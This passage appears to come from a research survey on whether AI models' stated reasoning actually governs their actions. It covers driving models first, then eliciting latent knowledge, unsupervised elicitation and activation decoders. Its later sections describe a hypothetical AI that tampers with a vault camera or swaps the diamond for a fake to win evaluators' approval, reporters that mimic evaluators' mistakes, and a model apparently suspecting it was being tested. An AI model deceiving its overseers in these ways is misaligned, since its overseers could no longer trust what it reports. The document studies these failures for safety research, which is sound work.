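In these experiments, true, sensible reasoning was poor evidence of what determined the path. Foutter and colleagues had people evaluate a leading driving model and similarly found that better reasoning didn't consistently go with better paths. But the experiments tested different things. Song and colleagues mainly tested whether a model needs reasoning to drive well, Manalu and colleagues whether a finished model responds to the reasoning's meaning, and Cercola and colleagues whether the model acts on a hazard it has detected.

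The best-supported explanation is that models learn shortcuts from the car's own motion. Human drivers mostly continue what they were doing a moment ago, so a model that extends the recent motion will usually match the recording. This shortcut causes errors only in the rare scenes where the driver had to react to something new. A model's driving must depend partly on the car's current speed, since no car can stop instantly, but the model should not continue at speed when there is an obstacle ahead, as Alpamayo-1.5 did.

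Another explanation is that the model produces its reasoning and its path in parallel. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, warns that some systems derive both from the same visual features, so the text can sound coherent without affecting the action. OmniDrive is built this way. In the four models that Manalu and colleagues tested, the text can influence the path, but training may leave that influence weak. AutoVLA fits this explanation well, because its stated direction usually matches its path, yet editing its text has little effect. Chembu and colleagues apply the explanation to driving models generally, but that goes too far for Alpamayo-1.5, whose path does respond to changes in the meaning of its reasoning.

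Training a model to write reasoning alongside its path can still be useful. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* reports that on difficult scenes, a model trained this way had an average path error of 0.87 m over six seconds, compared with 0.99 m for one trained on paths alone. Both figures are for the best of six predicted paths. Song and colleagues found no benefit, perhaps because they tested shorter drives and fewer of their scenes were difficult. Lower path error doesn't show that the model uses the reasoning when it drives.

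The training labels may also contribute, because people or models write them after the drive. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the path the human driver went on to take and asked it to explain that path. NVIDIA's labellers had to find the causes in the two seconds before the decision, so that they couldn't cite events the driver hadn't yet seen, but they still used the following six seconds to determine what the decision was. In both cases, the label is an outsider's guess at why the driver acted, written to agree with a known path. A model can learn to imitate both the explanation and the driving without learning to base the driving on the explanation. The labels are a plausible cause but the least tested one, since none of these experiments changed how the labels were written while keeping everything else the same.

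Results from the two Alpamayo models suggest that further training, for example with rewards for consistency between text and path, can strengthen the link between stated reasoning and driving. After reinforcement learning, the effect of negating the decision rose from 3% to 18% of the camera effect, and the effect of swapping it rose from 2% to 14%. But Alpamayo-1.5, which has this stronger link, is also the model that hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of 24 scenes.

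## How can stated facts be made to constrain the action?

In the driving models described so far, the written reasoning is one of several inputs to the path, and training determines how much it affects the path. Engineers have tried to strengthen the link between reasoning and path by adding a rule that removes paths contradicting a stated fact, by rewarding a model when its text and path agree, and by training a model on reasons recorded from the program that chose the path. Only the rule lets a stated fact change the path regardless of what the network has learned.

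### A rule that removes paths

Jain and colleagues added such a rule to Drive-JEPA, a driving planner that they otherwise left unchanged. Drive-JEPA proposes 32 paths for the next four seconds, scores them and picks the highest-scoring one. A separate vision-language model with 8 billion parameters writes a fact sheet about the same scene. The sheet lists the free width on each side, the neighbouring lanes, the traffic light and its stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the positions and speeds of other road users. It also gives the free distance, which is the distance to the first point where the car must stop. The sheet covers only the present moment, so a reviewer can compare every entry with a map or an annotation from that moment.

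The rule simulates how the car would follow each path and applies five clauses:

| Clause | The rule removes a path if |
|---|---|
| Width | a corner of the car goes more than 0.5 m outside the stated free width |
| Clearance | the car comes within 0.5 m of a listed road user, assuming that person or vehicle keeps its stated velocity |
| Oncoming traffic | the car enters a lane listed as oncoming |
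| Stop line | the car crosses the stop line of a light listed as red |
| Free distance | the front bumper goes more than 3 m past the stated free distance |

The car then takes whichever remaining path Drive-JEPA scored highest.

Suppose the sheet for the junction correctly gives a free distance of 15 m. One path keeps the car at 30 km/h, which would take it 33 m in four seconds. Its overrun is

33 m − 15 m = 18 m

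This overrun is more than 3 m, so the rule removes the path. A path that stops after 13 m has no overrun, so the rule keeps it. A path that stops after 17 m would hit the cyclist, but it passes this clause because it overruns by only 2 m. The 3 m tolerance allows for errors in the stated distance. The clearance clause has to remove the 17 m path, which it can do only if the sheet lists the cyclist in roughly the right place.

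If the model had written 9 m instead of 15 m, the 13 m path would overrun by 4 m and the rule would remove it. The car would stop earlier than necessary, and the log would show which clause and which number caused the early stop.

Even this rule can't always enforce the stated facts, because the car takes Drive-JEPA's original choice if all 32 paths break a clause. The paths tend to resemble one another, so they could all break a clause when the planner has missed a hazard and none of them brakes in time. Jain and colleagues tried a second version that shortens the chosen path so that it ends no more than 3 m past the stated free distance. That version always produces a path, but the free distance is the only fact it enforces.

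How useful either version is depends on how accurate the sheet is. Fine-tuning raised the share of real scenes for which the model produced a readable sheet from 7% to 100%. On 800 real scenes held back from training, the fine-tuned model found 86% of vehicles ahead but only 65% of red lights. In scenes where the car had to stop, the free distance it gave was within 2 m of the true distance 72% of the time, but it described the road as clear 20% of the time.

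### Would any change have helped?

Jain and colleagues tested the rule on navhard, a benchmark that combines real scenes with simulated situations that could follow from them. The maximum score is 100, with points for progress, comfort and lane keeping, but a collision or a red-light violation can cancel those points. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

| Facts used by the rule | Score | Gain over no rule | Gain over matched control |
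|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | | |
| Written by the model | 43.6 | +2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | +2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Exact, from maps and annotations | 45.6 | +4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | +3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The matched control changes the path in the same frames as the rule, but it takes the planner's next-best path without using any facts. This control is needed because the planner's first choice may be poor in difficult scenes, so almost any other path would score better. The rule clearly outscores the control when given exact facts, but its margin with the model's own facts could be due to chance. True facts can therefore improve driving through this rule, but the experiment doesn't establish that this model's facts do.

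The control is demanding because it changes the same frames as the rule, and the rule selects those frames. If the facts are a good indicator of where the planner's first choice is bad, the control also benefits.

A second control gave the rule a fact sheet from another scene. The rule scored 3.5 points higher with the correct scene's sheet. But with the wrong sheet, the score was about 1 point lower than with no rule, so part of the 3.5-point margin comes from false facts lowering the score.

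The results for the version that shortens paths would be misleading without controls. Jain and colleagues tested it in a stronger system, with added components that choose among paths and keep successive plans consistent. Those components don't use the stated facts, and they raised the navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8. Shortening the paths then added only 0.3 points on navhard and lowered the score by 2.0 on navtest, a larger set of real scenes. On the 344 navtest scenes where the original planner failed badly, shortening the paths gained 3.7 points. Using distances from other scenes scored only 0.6 points lower there, because stopping sooner helps a car that is about to crash whether or not the stated distance is right.

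Every change the rule makes has a recorded reason, but the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the 1,221 navhard frames where the rule used the model's facts to change the path. The researchers count a change as confirmed if the removed path fails the simulator's own test for that problem. Some of the unconfirmed changes may still have rested on true facts, since a path can pass within 0.5 m of a pedestrian without hitting them. The rule may have raised the score despite so many unconfirmed changes because an unnecessary change often lowers the score only slightly, whereas preventing a collision can save a scene's whole score.

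Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to two learned components. One, which re-scored the 32 paths, got 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them. The other, a retrained version of the planner's final stage, got 39.4 with the facts and 40.8 without them. Both differences could be due to chance. Removing the facts changed the first component's choice in more than a third of frames, so it did use them. But its chosen path agreed with the sheet only about half the time, and nobody can tell which fact influenced a given choice. Both components also did worse than the unmodified planner, so a better design might still benefit from the facts.

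### Rewarding agreement between text and path

When a driving network writes its own reasoning, no external rule makes its path follow the text. Rewarding the network for good paths doesn't reliably improve the reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared an Alpamayo model's outputs on 200 driving scenes before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the reasoning had changed and whether it fitted the scene. Sideways errors in the path fell most reliably when the reasoning had improved, but the path also often improved when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

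They therefore trained a planner of their own to produce a chain of steps that a critic could compare:

image → scene description → justification → manoeuvre → path

At the junction, the description might be "red light, cyclist waiting ahead" and the justification "the car has to stop behind him". The manoeuvre combines one of eight decisions about speed, such as "yield", with one of twelve about sideways movement, such as "keep to the lane".

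Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by what would happen if someone replaced a step with an alternative, z′:

P(path | step replaced by z′, same image and earlier steps) = average of P(path | manoeuvre), over the manoeuvres that follow from z′

If someone replaces "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right. The image must not influence the path in any other way that could restore the original one.

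Even a good driver couldn't satisfy this definition taken literally. The path could depend on the image only through one of 96 combinations of manoeuvres, and "yield" doesn't specify how hard to brake or how sharply the road bends. A planner that met the definition would be a strict bottleneck with a very short list of concepts, but the trained planner still has access to the image when it computes its path.

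Testing the definition means editing the text and computing the path again, which the researchers consider impractical as a direct training objective. Instead, they check whether five pairs agree:

- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

The last pair catches a car that names a suitable manoeuvre but doesn't do what its justification requires. For example, if the justification calls for a full stop and the car only slows down, its path may count as "yield" but still contradict the justification.

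Foutter and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, any planner that meets their definition of faithfulness passes all five checks. Each step comes from the previous one, so the information in a later step can be traced back to earlier ones. Agreement is therefore necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient, because a planner can choose its action without using its own text. A car that always brakes for cyclists and always writes "cyclist ahead, so yield" would pass every check even if deleting the text didn't change how it drove.

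The proof that agreement is necessary also relies on the questionable assumption that a step produced by the previous one must agree with it. A car that runs a red light because it wrote "green light" can meet the definition and still fail the first check. That check tests truth, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep separate from faithfulness. Rewarding truth makes sense when training a driver, but a low score on these checks doesn't always mean the reasoning is unfaithful.

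### What the consistency reward changed

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the five pairs in 40,000 examples, including some that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. On a sample of 100, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Foutter and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict these labels and used it as a critic:

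reward = −(average distance from the human driver's path) + Σ log(critic's probability that a pair agrees)

A separate term rewards the correct format. If the critic gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If it gives one pair 0.1 instead, the sum falls to −2.72, so a single contradiction is heavily penalized even when the path is good.

The training scenes came from the United States. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, and Gemini again judged whether "all pairs agree".

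| Training | Path error | All pairs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching the expert's reasoning as well | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio as well | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Compared with rewarding only accurate paths, the critic increased agreement by 18 percentage points, but it also increased path error by about 4%. The largest improvements over the next-best method were in how well the path matched the manoeuvre and the justification. With the critic, scene descriptions fitted the image 69% of the time, compared with 77% when the reward was for matching the expert's reasoning.

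Gemini also supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio, so the training reward and the test both depend on Gemini's judgments. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of mistake, a planner that learned to make that mistake would appear to improve.

The claim that this planner was 1.6 times as responsive to unusual hazards as Alpamayo-1.5 is based on very few cases. The researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and counted how often both the reasoning and the path responded appropriately. This planner's rate was 7.6% (about five scenes) and Alpamayo-1.5's was 4.6% (about three). The difference was larger when they judged only the path (31.8% against 15.4%), but that measure doesn't show whether the path responded because of the text.

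That test changed the images and let the model write its own text. To find out whether the reward made the path depend on the text, someone would have to edit the trained planner's text, as Manalu and colleagues did with Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues trained one comparison model with a reward that involved swapping in other stored reasoning, which is closer to rewarding the text's influence directly. Its text and path agreed about as often as when only accurate paths were rewarded (43.9%). But that doesn't show whether the text gained influence, because it could have done so without becoming more consistent with the path.

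A fixed program can replace the critic if the model writes in set fields. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, use rules to check whether the listed hazards, lanes and intentions fit the chosen manoeuvre. This makes the judgement repeatable and avoids training a critic. On 574 test scenes, their consistency score was 97.2%, but the planner chose the right manoeuvre only 80.1% of the time. A rule can confirm that braking fits a listed red light, but that doesn't establish that the light is red or that listing it caused the braking. *VeriDrive* (2026) also uses a rule checker to select training examples, and it states that the faithfulness of explanations needs a separate audit.

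### Reasons taken from the program that chose the path

Yang and colleagues had a large model choose the manoeuvre first and then write a rationale for it. They reversed the order before training a smaller model, so it learned to write the rationale first. Like the labels written after human drives, the large model's rationales explain decisions that had already been made.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from the actual decision process, by running conventional rule-based planners in a simulator and recording what each program computes while choosing its path. One planner keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. Another adds rules for changing lanes. The third proposes several paths, rejects unsafe ones, scores the rest and picks the best. For each type of scene, the researchers use the planner that drives it best in simulation.

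They convert each record into text with four parts: the scene, the constraint that applies, the candidates considered and the decision. For the junction, the text might list the car's speed, a cyclist 15 m ahead, a rejected path that would hit the cyclist, and a decision to brake. In the planner, these values determined the path. Without the cyclist, the planner would apply different constraints and could choose a different path.

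Gao and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to write this text and then the path. The table shows the average distance between the model's path and the rule-based planner's path over three seconds.

| Text before the path | Three cameras | Eight cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 0.54 m |
| Concise | 0.28 m | 0.27 m |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 0.26 m |

Most of the improvement came from the concise version, which gives the decision but not every step that led to it. The share of paths with an error above a set limit also fell, from 8.3% to 6.4% with three cameras and from 10.1% to 6.0% with eight. All these results come from simulated scenes, and the tests didn't expose the trained model to the consequences of its own driving.

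Gao and colleagues describe the reasoning as tied to the motion "by construction". That is true of the programs that produced the labels, but the network can still learn to predict both the text and the path from the image, without basing the path on the text. Writing the text could still improve the path by giving the network more computation or by training it to detect the cyclist. The researchers don't report testing whether changing the stated constraint or decision changes the path to match.

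Experiments with mazes give a reason to doubt that the steps a model writes constrain its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find routes through 30-by-30 grids. The training text recorded each step of A*, a search algorithm that follows exact rules, so the researchers could check every step a model wrote. Models trained only on correct records still sometimes wrote invalid steps and then gave a correct route.

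Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on records taken from other mazes, so the recorded steps were unrelated to the maze being solved. These models found routes about as well as models trained on the matching records, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Further reinforcement learning improved the routes without consistently making the steps more valid. So a model can benefit from training on a program's records without learning to reach its answer the way the program did.

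A short driving decision such as "brake for the cyclist" is very different from a long record of maze cells, and a network may be able to use it much more easily. But the maze results show which comparison is missing for driving. Training a model on another scene's constraints and decisions would show how much of the improvement depends on their content. Comparing the planner's labels with plausible explanations written afterwards for the same paths would show whether it matters that the recorded reasons were the real ones.

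Driving can be bad even when the recorded reasons for it are the real ones. When Gao and colleagues used only the planner with lane-changing rules as the teacher, the three-second error was 3.60 m with three cameras. They attribute the error to the planner's limited ability to handle turns and junctions. The planner's records still accurately described how it had chosen its paths.

Engineers could run the rule-based planner in the car and give it the network's stated facts. This would guarantee that those facts determine the path, as they did in *DeepDriving*, but the car would again depend on a fixed set of facts and on rules written in advance.

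### Checks in deployed driving systems

Several companies describe using readable outputs or explicit checks in their driving software, though they publish less detail than the researchers above. Waymo's model lists objects and road elements, which the company uses for validation even while the car is driving. A separate layer on the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based, so unlike the fact check, it isn't just a list of clauses.

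It is also unclear how independently the layer checks the scene. According to Waymo, the part of the model that generates paths also generates signals for validating them. If that part missed the cyclist, both the path and the signals could be wrong in the same way. In its account, Waymo doesn't specify which stated objects can cause the layer to reject a path, or how often it rejects one.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, explains more clearly why a rule needs stated facts. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, says the company encodes firm traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants, meaning conditions that must always hold. The system learns the rest of its driving from experts. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes how the software proposes many possible behaviours and ranks them several times a second, and how the ranking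 stage makes such rules easier to build in. Bagnell points out that engineers can write "don't depart the roadway" as a rule only if the system has a meaningful notion of "roadway".

The same statements help with repairs. *AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024) considers a truck that fails to move off at a green light. Engineers can check whether it missed the signal, misread the colour, predicted that another driver would run a red light, or made a bad decision from correct information. They can also test the colour reading without trying every possible arrangement of traffic. But some of this information may exist only as learned numbers, which engineers can't simply read. Bagnell also acknowledges that knowing the system classified the light as red doesn't explain why it did.

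*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a similar approach at General Motors. The network produces readable maps and tracks of other road users, which both the path generator and a set of guardrails can use. As at Waymo, the path generator also receives internal numbers that nobody can read, so it may not rely on the map. The guardrails act directly on the finished path. NVIDIA pairs the end-to-end software that runs Alpamayo with a separate, safety-certified perception and planning system. NVIDIA's product description doesn't explain which system prevails when they disagree.

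Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology, applies a check to the claim itself. In an example from Mobileye, a primary system predicts where the lane is and a guardian judges whether the prediction is valid. If it isn't, the car uses a prediction from a fallback system. If each system fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the combination fails with probability

3ε² − 2ε³

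If each of the three has a failure rate ε of 1% and they fail independently, at least two will fail together about 0.03% of the time. But if low sun blinds all three at once, their failures aren't independent, and that rate could be as high as 1%.

### Reasons in a safety case

Developers can use records of such checks in a safety case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use and environment. According to Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, it should contain an explanation of the system, the methods used to develop it, the measures used to validate it and the test results.

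The fact check could record every path it changed and the clause responsible. A reviewer could look up an entry such as "path removed: free distance 9 m", compare it with the map and find that the true distance was 15 m. She would then know why the car had stopped early and that the reason was wrong. If a learned component had changed the path instead, she could see the change but not which fact was responsible. The record is evidence of how the system works, but the developer still needs separate evidence that the facts are accurate enough.

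The record also omits any red light the model misses, because the stop-line clause is triggered only when the model reports one. If the model reports a red light that isn't there, the rule may remove a path and leave an entry for the reviewer to examine. On real scenes, the model missed about 35% of red lights, so a reviewer who examined only the rule's interventions could overlook the more dangerous error. The free distance was also less accurate in rare types of scene, where it was within 2 m of the truth in about half of cases, compared with nine in ten for common types.

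To find missed hazards, she would have to sample drives in which the rule did nothing and compare their fact sheets with maps and annotations. That would reveal the red lights missing from the fact sheets, but not the ball rolling into the road if the annotations had no way to record it either.

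## What if nobody can check the claim?

If the annotations have no field for a ball in the road, someone can watch the recording and add one, but other claims have no recording. Nobody can check a claim until the ground data become available, if they ever do.

The data needed to check "the light is red" already exist in the signal's log or, for a simulated street, in the simulator. People may still be unable to use such data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its lidar readings to a person. She receives the same data as the drone's software but can't interpret it, so the software may identify what is in front of the drone far better than she can.

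The claim "a child is standing behind the van" can be checked later, once the car has passed. Friedl and colleagues use Neptune as their historical example. Astronomers inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and nobody could check the claim until 1846, when Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope about one degree from where they had predicted.

If a car didn't swerve, there will never be data to check the claim that "swerving left would have hit the van". Claims about what a model believes can't be checked either, since nobody can observe a belief. Even a simple claim about an object in a room can be impossible to check if the system that makes the claim can also interfere with the sensors.

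### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes recent footage from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve.

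Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage looks the same in each case, so people approve all of them. But the predictor has to model the tampering to forecast the footage correctly, so it contains the information that people lack.

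Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report facts that people cannot check. Christiano and colleagues add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

### Two reporters with the same score

People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of reporter that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that.

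| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber tapes a photo of it over the lens | Tape, then a photo | No | No | No |
| The AI swaps it for a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes | None that anyone can trust |

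The reporters differ only in the last row, which can't be in the training data. They give the same answers on every other row, so they have the same training loss, and adding more cases of those kinds would not separate them. If the people who write the labels make predictable mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes.

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model itself considers most probable. Rewarding true answers can fail to train honesty, even though a capable enough model with enough evidence is truthful whenever it is honest. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that always earns the highest possible reward will give the evaluator's answers instead of its own. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during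 training, a method that rewards only behaviour may produce a model that repeats the evaluator's mistakes later.

The title means that a guarantee is impossible. The theorems don't give the probability of getting a human simulator, and the theorem about perfect evaluators covers only training methods that don't favor one model over another when both are equally capable. It doesn't apply to methods that examine a model's internal calculations or that happen to find translators more easily.

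### Better labels and earlier answers

Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can think of one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that a remedy isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail with real models.

One remedy is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer and loses reward. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, gets every label right. That reporter will still miss tampering that exploits a physical effect no human knows about.

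People could learn about such effects from AI assistants, which might break the science into small questions, as in factored cognition. But training a network to explain why a particular protein folds as it does may take far more computation than training one to predict how proteins fold. If so, the predictor will contain information that would take too much computation to explain to people, and the reporter can imitate the best-informed person that the available computation allows.

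Another remedy penalises the reporter for using the late stages of the predictor's calculation. This favours a direct translator, which can answer once the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, over a human simulator, which has to wait until the predictor has computed the footage. The penalty can fail if the robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently and steals it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond is sure to be safe or people are sure to think so will answer before the translator, and it will be wrong if he takes the diamond.

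### Why simplicity may favour the wrong reporter

A direct translator seems simpler than a human simulator. It needs something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator.

Which of the two is simpler can change as the predictor grows. The simulator's complexity depends on how people reason, so it stays fixed, but the translator's depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents people, the translator only has to count them. If it represents solid shapes, the translator must also define a person in terms of shapes, and if it represents atoms, the translator must define shapes in terms of atoms too. The simulator needs none of these definitions, because it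 uses only the footage and the actions. Once the translator's definitions are longer than the model of human reasoning, the penalty on complexity favours the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues concede that the atoms example is unrealistic, and worry more about networks whose concepts are messy and unlike any of ours. For some claims, though, translating a network's concepts into ours may be very simple. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites research in which a single direction in a language model's activations carried information about whether statements were true.

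Penalising computing time is more promising than penalising complexity, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to start again from the footage. Christiano and colleagues couldn't show that this advantage always holds, but they left open whether well-chosen training cases could make it large enough. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that their worst-case version of the problem is solvable.

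### An interpretation that makes the teacher right

A translator is a reporter that only attaches words to parts of the predictor and reads off the result. An objection from logic is that even if engineers could guarantee a translator, it would not be enough.

In logic, a sentence is true or false under an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to each term. Any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has at least one interpretation that makes them all true, and usually many. The human labels are such a set, and a large network has a huge number of parts to which their words could attach. Training might attach "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the diamond, or to its representation of a diamond-shaped image on the camera. Under the image interpretation, "the diamond is on the pedestal" is true whenever the camera shows it there. In the extreme case, a reporter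 could work out its teacher's answer and then construct an interpretation that makes it true.

The objection is right that agreement with labels can't determine what the reporter's words mean, but this is a smaller problem than it sounds because most of the unwanted interpretations are easy to rule out. Those that depend on coincidences in the network will fail as labels accumulate. Requiring one fixed dictionary for all questions rules out a reporter that invents a new one each time. The unwanted interpretation most likely to remain takes "diamond" to mean what people will see, which gives the same answers as a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues already treat the search for the right correspondence, which they call ontology identification, as a central part of the problem. Friedl and colleagues' theorems don't address it because they assume that the model and its developers divide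 the world into the same variables.

Some people who raise the objection would train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study what the parts of a network do. The reporter would learn the experts' mistakes too, but its training would at least depend on the predictor's internal structure.

An intervention could also test whether "diamond" refers to the diamond itself or to its image on camera. Researchers could take a scene in which they know the camera is replaying old footage, and change the internal values that the reporter reads as "diamond present" to "diamond absent". If those values represent the diamond itself, the predicted footage should still show one, because the recording hasn't changed, but if they represent the image, the diamond should disappear from the footage. The test works only for kinds of tampering that the researchers already understand.

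### From easy claims to hard ones

The simplest proposal is to train on easy claims and hope that the model answers hard ones in the same way. Researchers can test this proposal with claims that they can check themselves but that are hard for the model.

The results depend on how similar the easy and hard cases are. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on short instances of a task, such as three-step plans, also improved on longer ones under every training method except plain imitation. Accuracy still fell as the instances became more complex, and training brought almost no benefit, or even lowered accuracy, when the same procedure appeared in a different form. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had done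 on them. Training on either easy or hard questions did not bring consistent gains across the full range of difficulty.

Another approach uses no human labels. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this can match or exceed training on human labels. But a human simulator's answers could also be consistent, so consistency doesn't establish truth.

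In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches under less favourable conditions. In one test, a model had to choose which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This mention lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, whereas extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed it by less than 5. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

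These failures resemble the human simulator on a small scale, because the methods found what someone believes or which side a statement favours instead of what is true.

The best result for easy-to-hard training came from a test on computer commands. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to rank command sequences from safe to malicious. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did so 67% of the time. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in practice, no other method did better than 75%.

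The methods were also overconfident about claims that have no factual answer, giving political opinions scores nearly as extreme as those they gave maths solutions. Canavan and colleagues could detect all these failures because they had held back the correct answers. The same failures would go unnoticed on claims that nobody can check.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to make the step from easy to hard cases explicit. The model learns from evaluations labeled by quality, and after training it has to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. No training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method still depends on the model extrapolating in the intended direction.

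### Reading claims from activations

Researchers can train a second model to read a model's activations, instead of training the model itself to report what it knows. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) gave a language model an instruction and a question, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", and recorded its activations. Another model wrote questions and answers about how the first model would behave, for example that it would speak like a pirate. The researchers then trained a decoder, a copy of the original model, to answer those questions from the activations. In some examples they left out the activations for the instruction, so that the decoder couldn't simply copy the instruction's words.

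The decoder could answer questions about hidden instructions it had never seen. Using only the activations from the user's message, it was right 10.8 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which could read both the message and the reply. It also beat simple probes by 32 points at extracting facts about a person or thing from activations.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders on more varied tasks, and the decoders matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests. But the training data for both kinds of decoder come from cases where researchers know the answer, so it is still unclear whether training on easy claims carries over to hard ones. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also leave a decoder with blind spots for particular concepts.

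Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for labelled answers. One model turns an activation *h* into a written description, and another turns the description back into an activation *ĥ*. After a first stage that teaches them to use readable summaries, the two models learn together to minimise

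average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. If the describing model always wrote "it is morning" for red lights and "it is evening" for green ones, the other model could learn this code and reconstruct the activations perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes, since rewording the descriptions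 or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But "it is morning" would still identify red lights after translation, so this test can't rule out descriptions that are consistently false.

The descriptions made many false claims about what the model had read, which could be checked against the original text, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones. Claims about the model's own thinking are harder to judge. The study *how robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description probably misrepresents the computation, but the study doesn't call it false, because nobody can rule out that the model was processing something to do with dogs.

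Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't write that down. They couldn't observe the suspicion, so they checked whether its measured frequency changed as expected. It was higher in evaluations than in ordinary use, and it fell when they made the scenarios more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way. The evidence therefore supports a link between the descriptions and something that distinguishes tests from real use, but it doesn't establish that Claude believes it is being tested.

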